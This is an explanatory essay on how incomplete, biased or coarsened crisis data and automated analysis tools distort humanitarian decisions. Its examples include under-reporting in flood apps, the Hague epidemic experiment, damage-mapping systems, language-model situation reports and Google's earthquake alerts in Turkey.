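| How the town divides the parcels | East | West | Parcels that reach someone in need |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to reports | 100 | 200 | 250 |
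| Equally, ignoring the reports | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| In proportion to actual need | 200 | 100 | 300 |

A manager who treats the reports as accurate sends 50 parcels too many to the west, while 200 people in the east get nothing. Having no reports would have been better, because the manager would then have split the parcels equally and every parcel would have been used. In the terms of the previous section, this information has negative value for anyone who does not know how it was produced. Dividing the parcels by actual need is also fairer than an equal split, because two thirds of the people in need in each district then receive one.

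Collecting more reports through the app does not solve the problem. Paulus and colleagues distinguish random error, which varies from one measurement to the next, from systematic error, which is always in the same direction. Repeating a measurement averages out only the random error. If the town counts the reports every day for ten days, the daily averages will settle closer to 60 and 120, and the manager will become more certain of the wrong ranking.

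The one exception is an app that counts each person once, which would eventually catch up if people in the east stayed silent by chance and had a fresh 20 percent chance of reporting each day. After four days, about 177 people in the east and 150 in the west would have reported. But someone who is silent on Monday because they have no phone will probably still have none on Thursday.

### Correcting the count

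The correction is to divide the number of reports by the reporting rate:

Estimated need = reports / reporting rate

This gives 60 / 0.2 = 300 for the east and 120 / 0.8 = 150 for the west. But nobody can work out the reporting rate from the reports alone, because 60 reports could come from 60 people who all reported or from 600 people of whom a tenth did.

The manager can rank the districts without knowing their exact reporting rates. Since the west sent twice as many reports, the east has more people in need whenever the west's reporting rate is more than twice the east's. Estimating how many people need help is harder, especially where few of them report. If the manager's guess at each rate is off by up to 10 percentage points, the estimate for the west will be between 133 and 171, and the estimate for the east between 200 and 600.

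One way to estimate the reporting rates is to survey people found without the app. Volunteers could knock on randomly chosen doors until they have met 40 people in need in each of the two districts, and ask each person whether they had already reported. If the true rates were 20 and 80 percent, this survey would put the districts in the right order more than 99 times in 100. The 80 interviews would be more useful than thousands of further reports, provided the volunteers can reach every street. But they would take hours, and the delay could do harm, as it can when people wait for a forecast.

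Researchers have looked for ways to do this with less fieldwork. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) presents a method and tests it on reports of flooded streets in New York City after Hurricane Ida. The model treats a flood and a report of it as separate events, and takes into account that neighbouring areas tend to flood together, so an area with no reports has probably flooded if the areas around it have reports. One version also lets the reporting rate vary with residents' characteristics. The researchers fitted the model to reports from about the first four hours of the storm, by which time 8 percent of the city's census tracts had sent at least one, and compared its predictions with later reports.

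That comparison is useful but limited, because the later reports came through the same city service. A model could predict them well and still miss the floods that nobody ever reported. The method also depends on reports from neighbouring areas. *One country, multiple portraits* found that in GPS data, nearby areas carry information about each other's bias, and it presents this as useful for estimating bias where nobody can check it directly. But shared bias is also a danger for a method that relies on neighbours' reports, since a whole side of a city may send no reports at once.

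### A three-stage experiment with crisis professionals

In The Hague in January 2020, Paulus and colleagues tested whether analysts who can see that their data are incomplete will fix them. The 24 participants included eleven experienced analysts and ten experienced decision-makers, from organisations such as the Red Cross, MapAction and the US State Department. The other three were students, whom the researchers included because real crisis teams often have to absorb newcomers.

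The participants formed three groups, each responsible for one fictional country in an epidemic modelled on Ebola. The researchers adapted real data from the 2014 epidemic and introduced two gaps. In each country, they split the data for the district with the most cases between the analysts, so that each analyst's file contained only one month of that district's cases. In Noruwi, the district had 310 cases over four months and the next worst had 240, but one analyst's file contained only 5 of the 310. No single month's figures would have ranked the district higher than fifth out of 14. For the second gap, only one member of each group received the number of beds at each treatment facility. Everyone else received the same table with that column empty.

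In the first stage, the analysts had two and a half hours to prepare maps, tables or charts for the decision-makers. They could fill both gaps just by combining their files. They sat in the same room and had laptops, spreadsheet software and shared online folders.

All three groups noticed the gap in the case data. In one, an analyst found it strange to have only the second month for the worst district and asked to see a colleague's file. The group soon realised that everyone had different data, and somebody suggested merging the files. One group told the other two what it had found. Yet none of the groups corrected the data. Often, a member uploaded their own partial file to a shared folder, and the others used it as if it were complete. As the deadline approached, the analysts turned to finishing their maps, and every group presented case numbers that were too low for the worst district.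 No group noticed the gap in the bed data.

In the second stage, the decision-makers joined and had 60 minutes to place a limited number of ten-bed treatment centres, represented by building blocks, on a printed map. They first asked why some areas were empty and whether the data could be trusted. The analysts admitted that their files had differed, but the decision-makers did not insist on a correction, and people who held the missing data did not speak up. One decision-maker said, "Indecision kills." All three groups placed their centres using the partial counts.

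The participants also kept asking for more data, although the organisers had told them that none would come. In the experiments in the previous section, people paid or waited for information that could not change their decision. The professionals here did not use information that they already had between them and that could have changed theirs.

Paulus and colleagues mainly blame time pressure and the wish to have something ready to present. They also suggest that group members avoided conflict with each other and that analysts were too attached to their own files and favourite tools. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because all three groups worked under the same conditions. No group was given more time, for example.

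The third stage was a survey on what participants wanted to know next. Each participant saw one-sentence summaries of ten new datasets about the district they had given top priority. Five summaries supported the choice, for example by stating that many health workers there were infected, and five opposed it. Participants could request as many full datasets as they liked. On average, they chose 2.94 supporting and 1.82 opposing datasets (n = 17, p = .011). The researchers interpreted this as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes or has decided.

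They also conclude that it creates path dependence, in which an early decision keeps shaping later ones after better information arrives. The evidence for this is weaker. The participants never received the datasets and had no opportunity to move a treatment centre, so the survey shows which information they preferred but not whether they would have stuck to their decision. Some may also have had practical reasons for their choices, since anyone who has just sent most of the beds to a district will want details about its infected health workers. Because every group had worked with biased data, the experiment also cannot show that biased data made the preference stronger.

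This was a small exploratory study with only three groups, so a result such as "none corrected the data" is weak evidence of how often real teams fail to do so. The survey analysis includes only 17 of the 24 participants, and those from the same group had discussed the decision together, so their answers were not fully independent.

### What this suggests about automated analysis

The experiment's human analysts used ordinary office software and no AI, so the results cannot show whether an automated system would have done better, or whether the decision-makers would have questioned a machine's map more or less than a colleague's. The results do identify which parts of the task went wrong, and some of those parts would be easy to automate.

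A program can combine files with matching columns in seconds and has no presentation to worry about. A simple check for missing values would also have flagged the empty column of beds. The case data are more difficult. Each row in the file stood for one case, so a missing month looked exactly like a month without cases. A program with access to only one analyst's file would have drawn a neat map showing five cases in the worst district. The analysts discovered the problem because they compared files, and in a fully automated process there may be nobody to do so. (Models can also add errors of their own.)

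The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that a warning is enough. The analysts already knew that their case data were incomplete, and the decision-makers knew after a few minutes, so a warning label on the map would have added nothing new. Software that merged the files before anyone started drawing the map would have removed the problem without requiring anyone to stop and deal with it, but someone would first have had to give it all the files.

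### Are experts less biased?

*The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision-making* (Paulus, de Vries and colleagues, 2022) reports a second set of experiments, by a partly different team. The experiments used online surveys to compare 460 members of the public living through the Covid-19 pandemic, 50 government and non-profit workers, and 21 crisis experts with more than ten years' experience on average.

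In a test for confirmation bias, participants first said whether they would work with a company that wanted to try out AI and satellite technology for assessing crises. They then chose from ten article summaries, five in favour of using AI in humanitarian aid and five against.

| Group | Articles supporting their decision | Articles opposing it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (460) | 1.75 | 1.38 | < .001 |
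| Government and non-profit workers (50) | 1.78 | 1.30 | .089 |
| Crisis experts (21) | 1.38 | 1.67 | .602 |

The experts chose slightly more opposing articles, and the researchers conclude that the experts showed no confirmation bias. This seems to conflict with the epidemic experiment, whose participants were also mostly experienced. The conflict may only be due to the survey having just 21 experts, too few to reliably detect a real bias. The three groups also did not differ significantly (p = .312), so the survey does not establish that experts are less prone to confirmation bias than the public.

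Another difference between the two tasks is that the participants in The Hague had spent up to three and a half hours on their decision and had agreed on it with colleagues, while the survey's experts had just answered yes or no to a question about a fictional company. People may defend a decision more strongly after putting work into it, which would matter in a real crisis, but neither experiment tested this.

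The experts were susceptible to other biases. In one task, participants estimated the average Covid-19 funding that the United Nations had given to each country, after seeing either a very low or a very high figure. The experts' average estimate was $11.4 million after the low figure and $18.0 million after the high one. This is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have already seen. It could lead people to give too much weight to the first case count in an epidemic.

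Another task asked people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. Nine of 12 experts chose the certain outcome when they read about lives saved, but only two of nine did when they read about lives lost. Among the public, the share fell from 84 to 64 percent. The researchers conclude that this framing effect was weakest among experts, but these counts suggest the opposite. The statistical model they cite appears to measure how often each group chose the certain outcome overall, not how much the wording changed their choices. There were too few experts to be confident in either conclusion.

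All three groups also rated other people's decisions as more biased than their own. If professionals generally think this way, many will agree that crisis data need careful checking but see no need to check their own conclusions.

### How early data can confirm themselves

Decision-makers often have to act on rough early assessments. *Better crisis data, faster recovery* (Qehaja, 2026) explains that after the earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, the United Nations Development Programme used a rapid digital assessment to identify likely damage and priorities while more detailed assessments were still under way. Acting on an early assessment is sensible when delay would do harm. But the assessment can also determine where people look next, and they may then treat whatever they find there as independent support for it.

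Bayes' rule shows where the error lies. It can be written in terms of odds:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose the manager of the river town starts with even odds on which district needs more food, and believes that the needier district sends more reports on 80 percent of days. On the first day, the west sends more reports. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of the west, a probability of 80 percent. If the west sends more reports again the next day and the manager counts this as new evidence, the odds rise to 16 to 1.

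A rational manager would also consider how the reports came in. Suppose this manager thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the app is so lopsided that the west will always send more reports, whichever district needs more food. Otherwise the app works as before. After n days with the west ahead every time, the likelihood ratio is

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2ⁿ)

The two managers see the same reports but reach very different beliefs about whether the west needs more food:

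| Days with the west ahead | Counting each day as independent | Allowing for a lopsided app |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 94% | 61% |
| 3 | 98% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 57% |

The second manager's confidence barely changes after the first day and eventually falls. An app that was right 80 percent of the time would be wrong about one day in five, so an unbroken run of reports favoring the west suggests that something other than need is determining them. The exact figures depend on the 50 percent assumption, but any manager who takes this possibility seriously will learn much less from repeated reports than one who ignores it.

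The problem gets worse when people use their beliefs to decide where to look for more information. Suppose the town has nine survey teams, each able to register ten people in need per day, whether or not those people have used the app. Going by the reports, the manager sends six teams to the west and three to the east. They register 60 people in the west and 30 in the east, the same two-to-one ratio as in the reports. The teams would have registered these numbers whichever district was worse off, because both districts have more people in need than the teams can register. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the manager should not become any more confident, even though a second source seems to have confirmed the first.

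Sending more teams to the west may be reasonable, since the manager believes more people need help there, but it is a mistake to forget this decision when interpreting the results. To compare the districts, the manager could ask how many doors the teams knocked on before they found ten people in need. That number would differ between the districts if the level of need differed. Confirmation bias makes the manager less likely to ask such questions, because a person who already believes that need is greater in the west has little desire to check the east.

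In an epidemic, the response can also be part of the feedback loop. A new treatment centre diagnoses patients who live nearby, so reported cases may rise in its district while staying low in a district that did not receive one.

Funding can bias data in a similar way. Paulus and colleagues found that donors in Yemen paid for data on their own priorities, then used the results to justify further spending on them. Other problems lacked the data to attract funding. An organisation can gather evidence on domestic abuse, for instance, only once it has shelters and staff whom victims can turn to, but donors were reluctant to pay for these without evidence. A donor who considered how the data were collected would not take a lack of recorded cases to mean a lack of abuse.

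Cuts to foreign aid have since reduced data collection on a larger scale. Because of such cuts, nobody knew where many of the people short of food were in 2025, according to the Center for Global Development's *Impact Data Helped Saved PEPFAR. What About Everything Else?* (2026). Heilprin's *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data as U.N. seeks $8B* (2026) reports that by October 2026 monitoring systems and needs assessments were at risk, and relief organisations were struggling to identify the people in greatest need. The think tank's *We Don’t Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* (2026) warns that missing evidence becomes an excuse for doing nothing. Nobody has measured how much aid has gone astray for lack of data, partly because surveys are missing. Automated sources such as phone records and satellite images could fill some of the gaps cheaply, but analysts need surveys to find out whom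 those sources leave out.

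## Automated analysis: from data to an assessment

Even complete and unbiased data are of little use until someone turns them into an assessment, such as a map of which districts are in danger. Software that does this has to leave out most of the data, because nobody can plan an evacuation from 5,000 messages and a large collection of photographs. Leaving out a detail does harm when it would have changed the decision.

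### Six steps from data to display

An analysis system may carry out up to six steps, and each can lose something.

| Step | Example in the river town | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Discard messages unrelated to the flood | A relevant message in unusual wording |
| Classify | Label each message as damage, weather or a request for help | Details that fit none of the labels |
| Combine | Merge gauge readings, messages and photographs by district | Disagreement between the sources |
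| Forecast | Estimate each district's chance of flooding | Doubt about the estimate itself |
| Summarise | Write a one-page report | Hedges and minority reports |
| Display | Colour each district red or green | The probability behind the colour |

The language model from Texas A&M University filters social media posts and classifies each one by type of event, informativeness, and the kind of humanitarian information it contains. Google's systems forecast river floods up to seven days ahead in around 150 countries, according to the company publication *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026).

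Filtering is hard because relevance depends on the task. A photograph of a fallen tree doesn't help someone estimate the depth of the water, but someone routing the buses needs it. The National Research Council's *Complex Operational Decision Making in Networked Systems of Humans and Machines* (2014) pointed out that this gives people a reason to keep more data than they need.

### What a red or green light leaves out

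Coarsening means replacing a signal with a less detailed one, and its drawbacks are clearest at the display step. Suppose the manager of the river town is now responsible for many separate areas. As before, evacuating an area means a loss of 10 units, and a flood means a loss of 100 if people are still at home, so evacuation is worthwhile when the probability of a flood is above 10 percent. An accurate forecast gives each area one of three probabilities.

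| Chance of flooding | Share of areas | Best action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | Stay | 2 |
| 30% | 30% | Evacuate | 10 |
| 80% | 10% | Evacuate | 10 |

A manager who sees the probabilities has an average expected loss of

0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.2

Without a forecast, the manager knows only that the average chance of flooding is 18.2 percent. The best choice is then to evacuate every area, which gives a loss of 10.

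Now suppose the software replaces the probabilities with a light that turns red above 50 percent. The manager evacuates the red areas, which are the ones at 80 percent. The green areas include those at 2 percent and those at 30 percent, with an average of 11.3 percent. That is above the threshold for evacuating, so a rational manager evacuates the green areas too. The expected loss is 10, the same as with no forecast.

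Few people would order an evacuation under a green light, though. A manager who reads green as safe leaves people at home in the areas at 30 percent, where the expected loss is 30:

0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 11.2

This manager would do better to switch off the display and evacuate everyone.

The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that no decision-maker who uses a signal rationally does better with a coarsened version of it, whatever their costs and losses. Anyone who can see the probabilities can work out what colour the light would be and act on the colour if that were best, so the detailed signal allows every decision that the coarse one allows. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one signal is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, the other must be a coarsened version of it, perhaps with random noise added. Many pairs of signals have no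 such ranking, since a satellite map, for example, may be better for one user and a round of phone calls for another.

Grouping probabilities into colours does no harm if each colour covers only cases that call for the same action. A light that turns red above 10 percent gives the manager an expected loss of 5.2, the same as the probabilities do. But it is useless to a company whose factory shutdown costs 50 and prevents a loss of 100. The company should shut down only when the probability is above 50 percent, and the red areas average 42.5 percent under this light, so it would never shut down. The other light suits the company perfectly. An agency that serves both the manager and the company needs to show the probabilities, or at least three colours.

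### Why less detail can still help

Blackwell's result takes no account of the time and effort it takes to read a signal. Suppose the manager has 100 areas to decide on, can check only 40 of the probabilities before the deadline, and evacuates the remaining areas to be safe. If the 40 are a random selection, the average loss is

0.4 × 5.2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.1

With the light that turns red above 10 percent, the manager can check all 100 areas at a glance, and the loss falls to 5.2. The light also makes a tired manager less likely to misread a column of figures or forget the threshold.

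This is consistent with Blackwell, because a manager who leaves 60 figures unread is not using the whole signal. The benefit also depends on setting the right threshold. The light that turns red above 50 percent is just as quick to read, but it leaves the manager worse off than checking 40 probabilities. If the screen has room, software can show the probability beside the colour so that no information is lost.

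### Damage maps

After a disaster, relief organisations use damage maps to decide where to send search teams and how much shelter to prepare. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that, together with its predecessors, has supported the response to 31 disasters since early 2023. An analyst outlines some damaged buildings, intact buildings and background on a satellite image taken after the disaster. The software trains a small model on these labels, applies it to the whole image, and lays the result over an existing map of building outlines to estimate how much of each building is damaged. One round takes an hour or two. In a faster version, the analyst clicks on a few buildings and the map updates within seconds.

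After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the team checked samples of its maps. Recall, or hit rate, is the share of damaged buildings that the map marks as damaged. Precision is the share of marked buildings that are actually damaged.

| Area | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Black River | 96% | 82% |
| Montego Bay | 86% | 71% |
| St. Elizabeth | 76% | 91% |

In Black River, cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings. The system marks such buildings as unknown. On a simpler map that coloured only damaged buildings, the hidden ones would have looked intact.

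The scores measure how well the maps agree with a person's reading of the images, so they leave out damage that can't be seen from above, such as a ruined interior under an intact roof. Checks on the ground are rarer. In one, after the 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, an earlier version of the system reached 80 percent recall and 86 percent precision against field data.

The results were worse in Turkey. Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, compared Microsoft's and Google's maps of damage from the 2023 earthquakes with the condition of 38 hospitals and dialysis centres. Each map identified only three of the seven damaged sites, but correctly classified 94 to 97 percent of the others as undamaged. With so few damaged sites, the true detection rate could be between 10 and 82 percent.

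Their breakdown by type of site gives some reason to distrust checks that rely on images. The researchers had judged the hospitals from satellite images, and Microsoft's map found all three damaged hospitals while Google's found two. For the dialysis centres, they had information from the Turkish Nephrological Institute. Microsoft's map found none of the four damaged centres and Google's found one, but four centres are too few to establish that image-based checks are unreliable.

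To compare the maps, the researchers also coarsened both to a yes or no for each building, and counted a building on Microsoft's map as damaged if more than 40 percent of its outline appeared damaged. Google's developers had set a threshold for each city at the point where precision equals recall, so that there are as many false alarms as missed buildings. A rescue team that would rather search ten intact buildings than miss a collapsed one needs a much lower threshold, and cannot set one if it receives only the yes-or-no map.

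When the researchers instead gave each site the damage level of its neighbourhood, Microsoft's map identified five of the seven damaged sites, but with more false alarms. The neighbourhood figure adds information about the surrounding buildings, and anyone with the full map could calculate it, so this result does not show that coarser information helps a rational user.

Drones take much sharper pictures than satellites. According to *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025), damage labels from drone and satellite images disagreed for 29 to 36 percent of buildings, and the satellite labels tended to understate the damage. But automated analysis of drone images also makes mistakes. In *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report on a May 2026 exercise in Florida and Missouri that included an automated system called CLARKE. It took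 an average of 3.5 minutes per site and labelled about 83 percent of buildings correctly. However, only 31 of the 320 buildings were damaged, so labelling every building undamaged would have been correct about 90 percent of the time. CLARKE also marked 35 percent of the road length as damaged, when the true figure was about 5 percent, and the researchers concluded that the road model was not ready for use.

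### Situation reports by language models

A situation report is a dated document in which an organisation describes current needs, the response so far and the key figures. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) describes a system that produces such reports without human help and was tested on 1,117 documents about 13 disasters and conflicts. The software splits the documents into short passages and groups the passages by topic. Language models then write questions about each group, discard unsuitable ones, answer the rest with citations, and condense the answers into summaries.

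Annotators checked 983 claims in the answers. The cited passages fully supported 76.4 percent of the claims and partly supported another 5.9 percent. Between 13 and 18 percent had no support, depending on which of the paper's inconsistent figures is correct. The researchers classed 3 percent of the citations as hallucinations, meaning the model had made up the content.

On the advice of humanitarian experts, the filter rejects questions that are too political, too vague, about other places or about the long term. It wrongly rejected about a quarter of the questions that people judged worth keeping. The rule against political questions could also exclude useful ones. In Yemen, for example, a question about who was blocking access to a district might count as political, but the answer could explain why the district was blank on the food map.

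A report can be faithful to its sources and still leave out most of the important information. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 261 reports that language models had written from tweets with 121 professional reports on the same five disasters. An AI judge scored each report on how fully it covered 15 topics. For Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, the best set of machine reports scored 0.827 and the professional reports scored 0.821, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other AI judges scored the professional reports higher.

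For the three disasters with the most data, the machine reports contained only 5 to 11 percent of the figures in official reports from the same day. They also stated their date and issuing organisation less often. Most of the missing figures were never in the tweets, so a better model could not have recovered them. A manager who sees a full set of headings may not realise how many figures are missing. The study used a sample of English-language tweets, and a system with access to official data would presumably do better.

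### Calibration and unfamiliar conditions

To apply the 10 percent threshold, the manager needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that floods occur in 30 percent of the areas marked 30 percent, 80 percent of those marked 80 percent, and so on. Poor calibration does harm when it moves an area across the threshold. If the software shows 50 percent for areas whose true chance is 30 percent, the manager still evacuates them, so the error adds no loss. If it shows 5 percent, the manager does not evacuate them, and the average loss rises from 5.2 to 11.2, as it did for the manager who read green as safe.

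Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecast of 18.2 percent for every area is perfectly calibrated, but the manager can't use it to decide which areas to evacuate.

A model can also be well calibrated in ordinary conditions but badly wrong in a rare event. This can happen because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, trained eight versions of a damage model on images from six disasters and tested them on four others. The best version scored 0.554, where a perfect score is 1 and random guessing scored 0.175. After Hurricane Debby in 2024, CLARKE did poorly in the mountains of Pennsylvania, probably because its training images included no mountains. HASTE avoids part of this problem by training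 a new model for each disaster.

As with the town's flood warning, a mark on a damage map is less likely to be correct where damage is rare. If the map has the same error rates as that warning, 90 percent of the marked buildings are damaged in an area where half of all buildings are, but only 50 percent in an area where a tenth are. A user who remembers how often the marks were right after a major hurricane will trust them too much after a smaller storm.

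The manager can allow for unfamiliar conditions. Suppose the software puts the chance of a flood at 2 percent, but the rain is heavier than any in its training data. The manager thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the forecast is meaningless tonight, in which case the risk is more like 40 percent. The overall probability is

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 13.4 percent

so the manager should evacuate. Someone who sees only the 2 percent has no reason to do this calculation. Software could prompt it by flagging that the rainfall is outside the range of its training data.

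### Lost doubts and minority reports

Language models can also distort probabilities by changing a few words. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models reword sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model, which the researchers had checked against human judgements, compared how certain the two versions sounded. Depending on the model and the task, 13 to 75 percent of the new versions differed in certainty from the original. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

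The effect can build up when a model repeatedly rewords its own versions. In one model's versions of the radiology sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20 percent after one round to 40 percent after five. Telling models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but around 40 percent of the new versions still distorted it. People also drop doubts when they retell findings. The study did not include crisis reports, but a field report may pass through several summaries before it reaches a minister.

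When a summary omits a hedge such as "probably", the reader's estimate of the probability moves towards 0 or 100 percent. Suppose an engineer reports that a levee has "probably held", leaving a 15 percent chance of flooding. The manager should evacuate, because the expected loss is 10 from evacuating and 15 from staying. If the summary reads "the levee has held", the manager may put the chance of flooding at 2 percent and stay. Conversely, changing "may be leaking" to "is leaking" can cause an unnecessary evacuation.

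Summaries can also leave out what only a few people report. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models summarise 1,000 opinions on public policy questions. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

In a flood, the unusual reports may be the most informative. Suppose the chance of flooding is 5 percent. Of 100 residents who send messages, 98 report dry streets and two report water rising from the drains. If two such reports are ten times as likely when a flood is coming as when one isn't, they raise the probability to about 34 percent. Someone who reads a summary that mentions only the dry streets would still estimate 5 percent. Some isolated reports are rumours or mistakes, so the summary shouldn't present them as fact, but it could give their number and location.

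### Losing touch with the raw reports

In 2020, van Wynsberghe and Comes warned about aid workers in the field losing context and skills. Analysts who no longer handle raw reports face a similar risk. Someone who reads messages all day learns which volunteers exaggerate and may notice when a village that usually sends many messages goes quiet, much as the analysts in The Hague noticed the gap in their case data.

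The CLARKE exercise shows how information about the images can be lost before a map reaches emergency managers. In this kind of workflow, the drone teams, the person running the software and the emergency managers usually have no direct contact with one another. CLARKE mislabelled some buildings, probably because of shadows in photographs taken early or late in the day. The pilots knew when they had flown, but a manager looking at the finished map would not. Users may also not ask how a system was tested. When Manzini and colleagues trained 91 disaster practitioners to use such a system in 2025, the group asked only one question about how the researchers had evaluated the model.

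Loss of skill would take longer to appear. People learn to recognise damage in photographs by practising, so if software labels every building, new analysts may never become good enough to check its work. This is plausible, but none of these studies followed analysts over time to test it. With HASTE, an analyst still gets some practice by labelling buildings by hand after each disaster.

The main counterargument is that overloaded people already discard most of the information they receive. At recent disasters, drone teams delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than the experts on the scene could interpret. Without an automated filter, people would often review only a small part of the material.

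Suppose the river town receives 5,000 messages, two of which mention water rising from the drains, and an analyst has time to read 200. If the analyst picks messages at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the two is 8 percent. A filter that selects 200 messages does far better, even if it wrongly discards a quarter of the relevant ones. The chance that at least one of the two gets through is 94 percent if the filter's errors are independent, and 75 percent if it keeps or discards both together, perhaps because they are in the same dialect.

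The filter may, however, make the same mistake every day, whereas random reading misses different messages each time. Analysts could look for repeated mistakes by also reading a random sample of the discarded messages. If they read 50 and find nothing relevant, they can be fairly confident that less than 6 percent of the discards are relevant. Nearly 300 of the 4,800 discarded messages could still be relevant, so analysts could use a sample this small to discover that the filter was rejecting messages in a whole dialect, but they would probably miss the two reports about the drains.

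## Automated choice: recommendations, triggers and the values built into them

Deciding what to do requires more than an assessment. If the software estimates a 30 percent chance of flooding, the manager of the river town evacuates because staying through a flood would be much worse than evacuating unnecessarily. A machine that chooses the action therefore needs a forecast and a value for how bad each kind of mistake would be, and someone has to supply that value.

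### Four ways of sharing a choice

Designers can leave the manager more or less of the decision.

| Arrangement | In the river town | What is left for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| A list of options | Software lists evacuating one district, both or neither | Compare the options and pick one, or think of another |
| One recommendation | Software recommends evacuating both districts | Accept it, or find grounds to reject it and work out an alternative |
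| Action unless vetoed | Software announces that it will order the evacuation in ten minutes | Notice the announcement and find a reason to stop it in time |
| Action without consultation | A river gauge starts the sirens | Set the rule beforehand and deal with the results afterwards |

A manager who gets a list of options from software still makes most of the decision, but will probably pick something on the list. If the list leaves out evacuating only the hospital and having everyone else stay at home, a tired manager may never consider it. Software that also ranks the options needs a measure of how bad each outcome would be, so it already contains some value judgments.

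A manager who receives a single recommendation has nothing to compare it with. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, describes a local emergency manager who wanted to focus people's attention on the risk from Hurricane Isaias and asked a chatbot for a graphic of the winds it might bring to the Alabama coast. The graphic did what the manager wanted but was meteorologically wrong, and checking it against the request would not have revealed the mistake.

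When software acts unless a manager vetoes it, not responding has the same effect as approving the action. The veto only helps if the manager has the time and information to use it well. A manager who receives 20 announcements of planned actions at once, each with a ten-minute deadline, has an average of 30 seconds to review each one.

When a system acts without human approval, the human choice is the rule someone wrote months earlier. Comes identifies two reasons for automating to this degree. People may have only seconds to act, or they may have days but the designers want the decision to be transparent, repeatable and free of political motives.

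### When only seconds are available

An earthquake produces fast, weak waves followed by slower, stronger ones. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system uses the motion sensors in phones to detect the shaking, estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, and sends alerts to phones in places the strong waves have not yet reached. *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela* (Simon, 2026) gives the speed of the strong waves as 3 to 3.5 kilometres per second. If a seismologist took 30 seconds to approve each alert, the strong waves would travel another 90 to 105 kilometres, and everyone they reached in that time would feel the shaking before getting the alert.

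The system sends a "Be Aware" alert where it expects weak shaking and a "Take Action" alert where it expects moderate or stronger shaking. Only the "Take Action" alert fills the screen, sounds a loud alarm and overrides the phone's Do Not Disturb setting.

The software still has to choose between sending an alert and waiting for more data. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) explains that the first few seconds provide little data about the magnitude, but each second of waiting shortens the warning by a second. The choice is harder in large earthquakes, because the fault may still be breaking when the first alert goes out.

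In February 2023, Google's earthquake alert system badly underestimated two earthquakes in south-east Turkey that killed more than 55,000 people. The first struck at 04:17, when many people were asleep. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google could have sent Take Action alerts to ten million people, giving them up to 35 seconds of warning, but sent only 469. Another half a million people got the quieter alert, which would not have woken anyone whose phone was on Do Not Disturb.

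Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* reports that the alert system first estimated the magnitude at 4.5, about seven seconds after the earthquake began, and that its highest estimate was 4.9. The true magnitude was 7.8. Because the scale is logarithmic, an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9.

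| Earthquake in Turkey | Magnitude | Highest estimate | Take Action alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023, first | 7.8 | 4.9 | 469 |
| February 2023, second | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8,158 |
| April 2025 | 6.2 | Just over 6.0 | To areas with about 117,000 people, all after the shaking arrived |

In their *Science* paper, *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025), Google's researchers blamed limitations in the detection algorithms, the BBC reports. They changed the algorithm and simulated the first earthquake again, this time generating ten million Take Action alerts. This is weak evidence of how the algorithm would perform in the next earthquake, because they had changed it in response to this one.

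The April 2025 earthquake near Istanbul was a fairer test. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, report in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that the system detected it in 5.3 seconds. Be Aware alerts covered 90 percent of the people in the area of at least weak shaking before the shaking reached them, with a median warning of 56 seconds. The stronger Take Action alerts covered only about 1 percent of the roughly eight million people who experienced moderate or stronger shaking, and came 7 to 18 seconds too late. The system had underestimated the magnitude by less than 0.2, which was enough to make the alert area too small.

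Most of those people had already received the quieter alert, and the earthquake struck at lunchtime, so the error probably did limited harm. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that at night the Be Aware alerts would not have woken most people.

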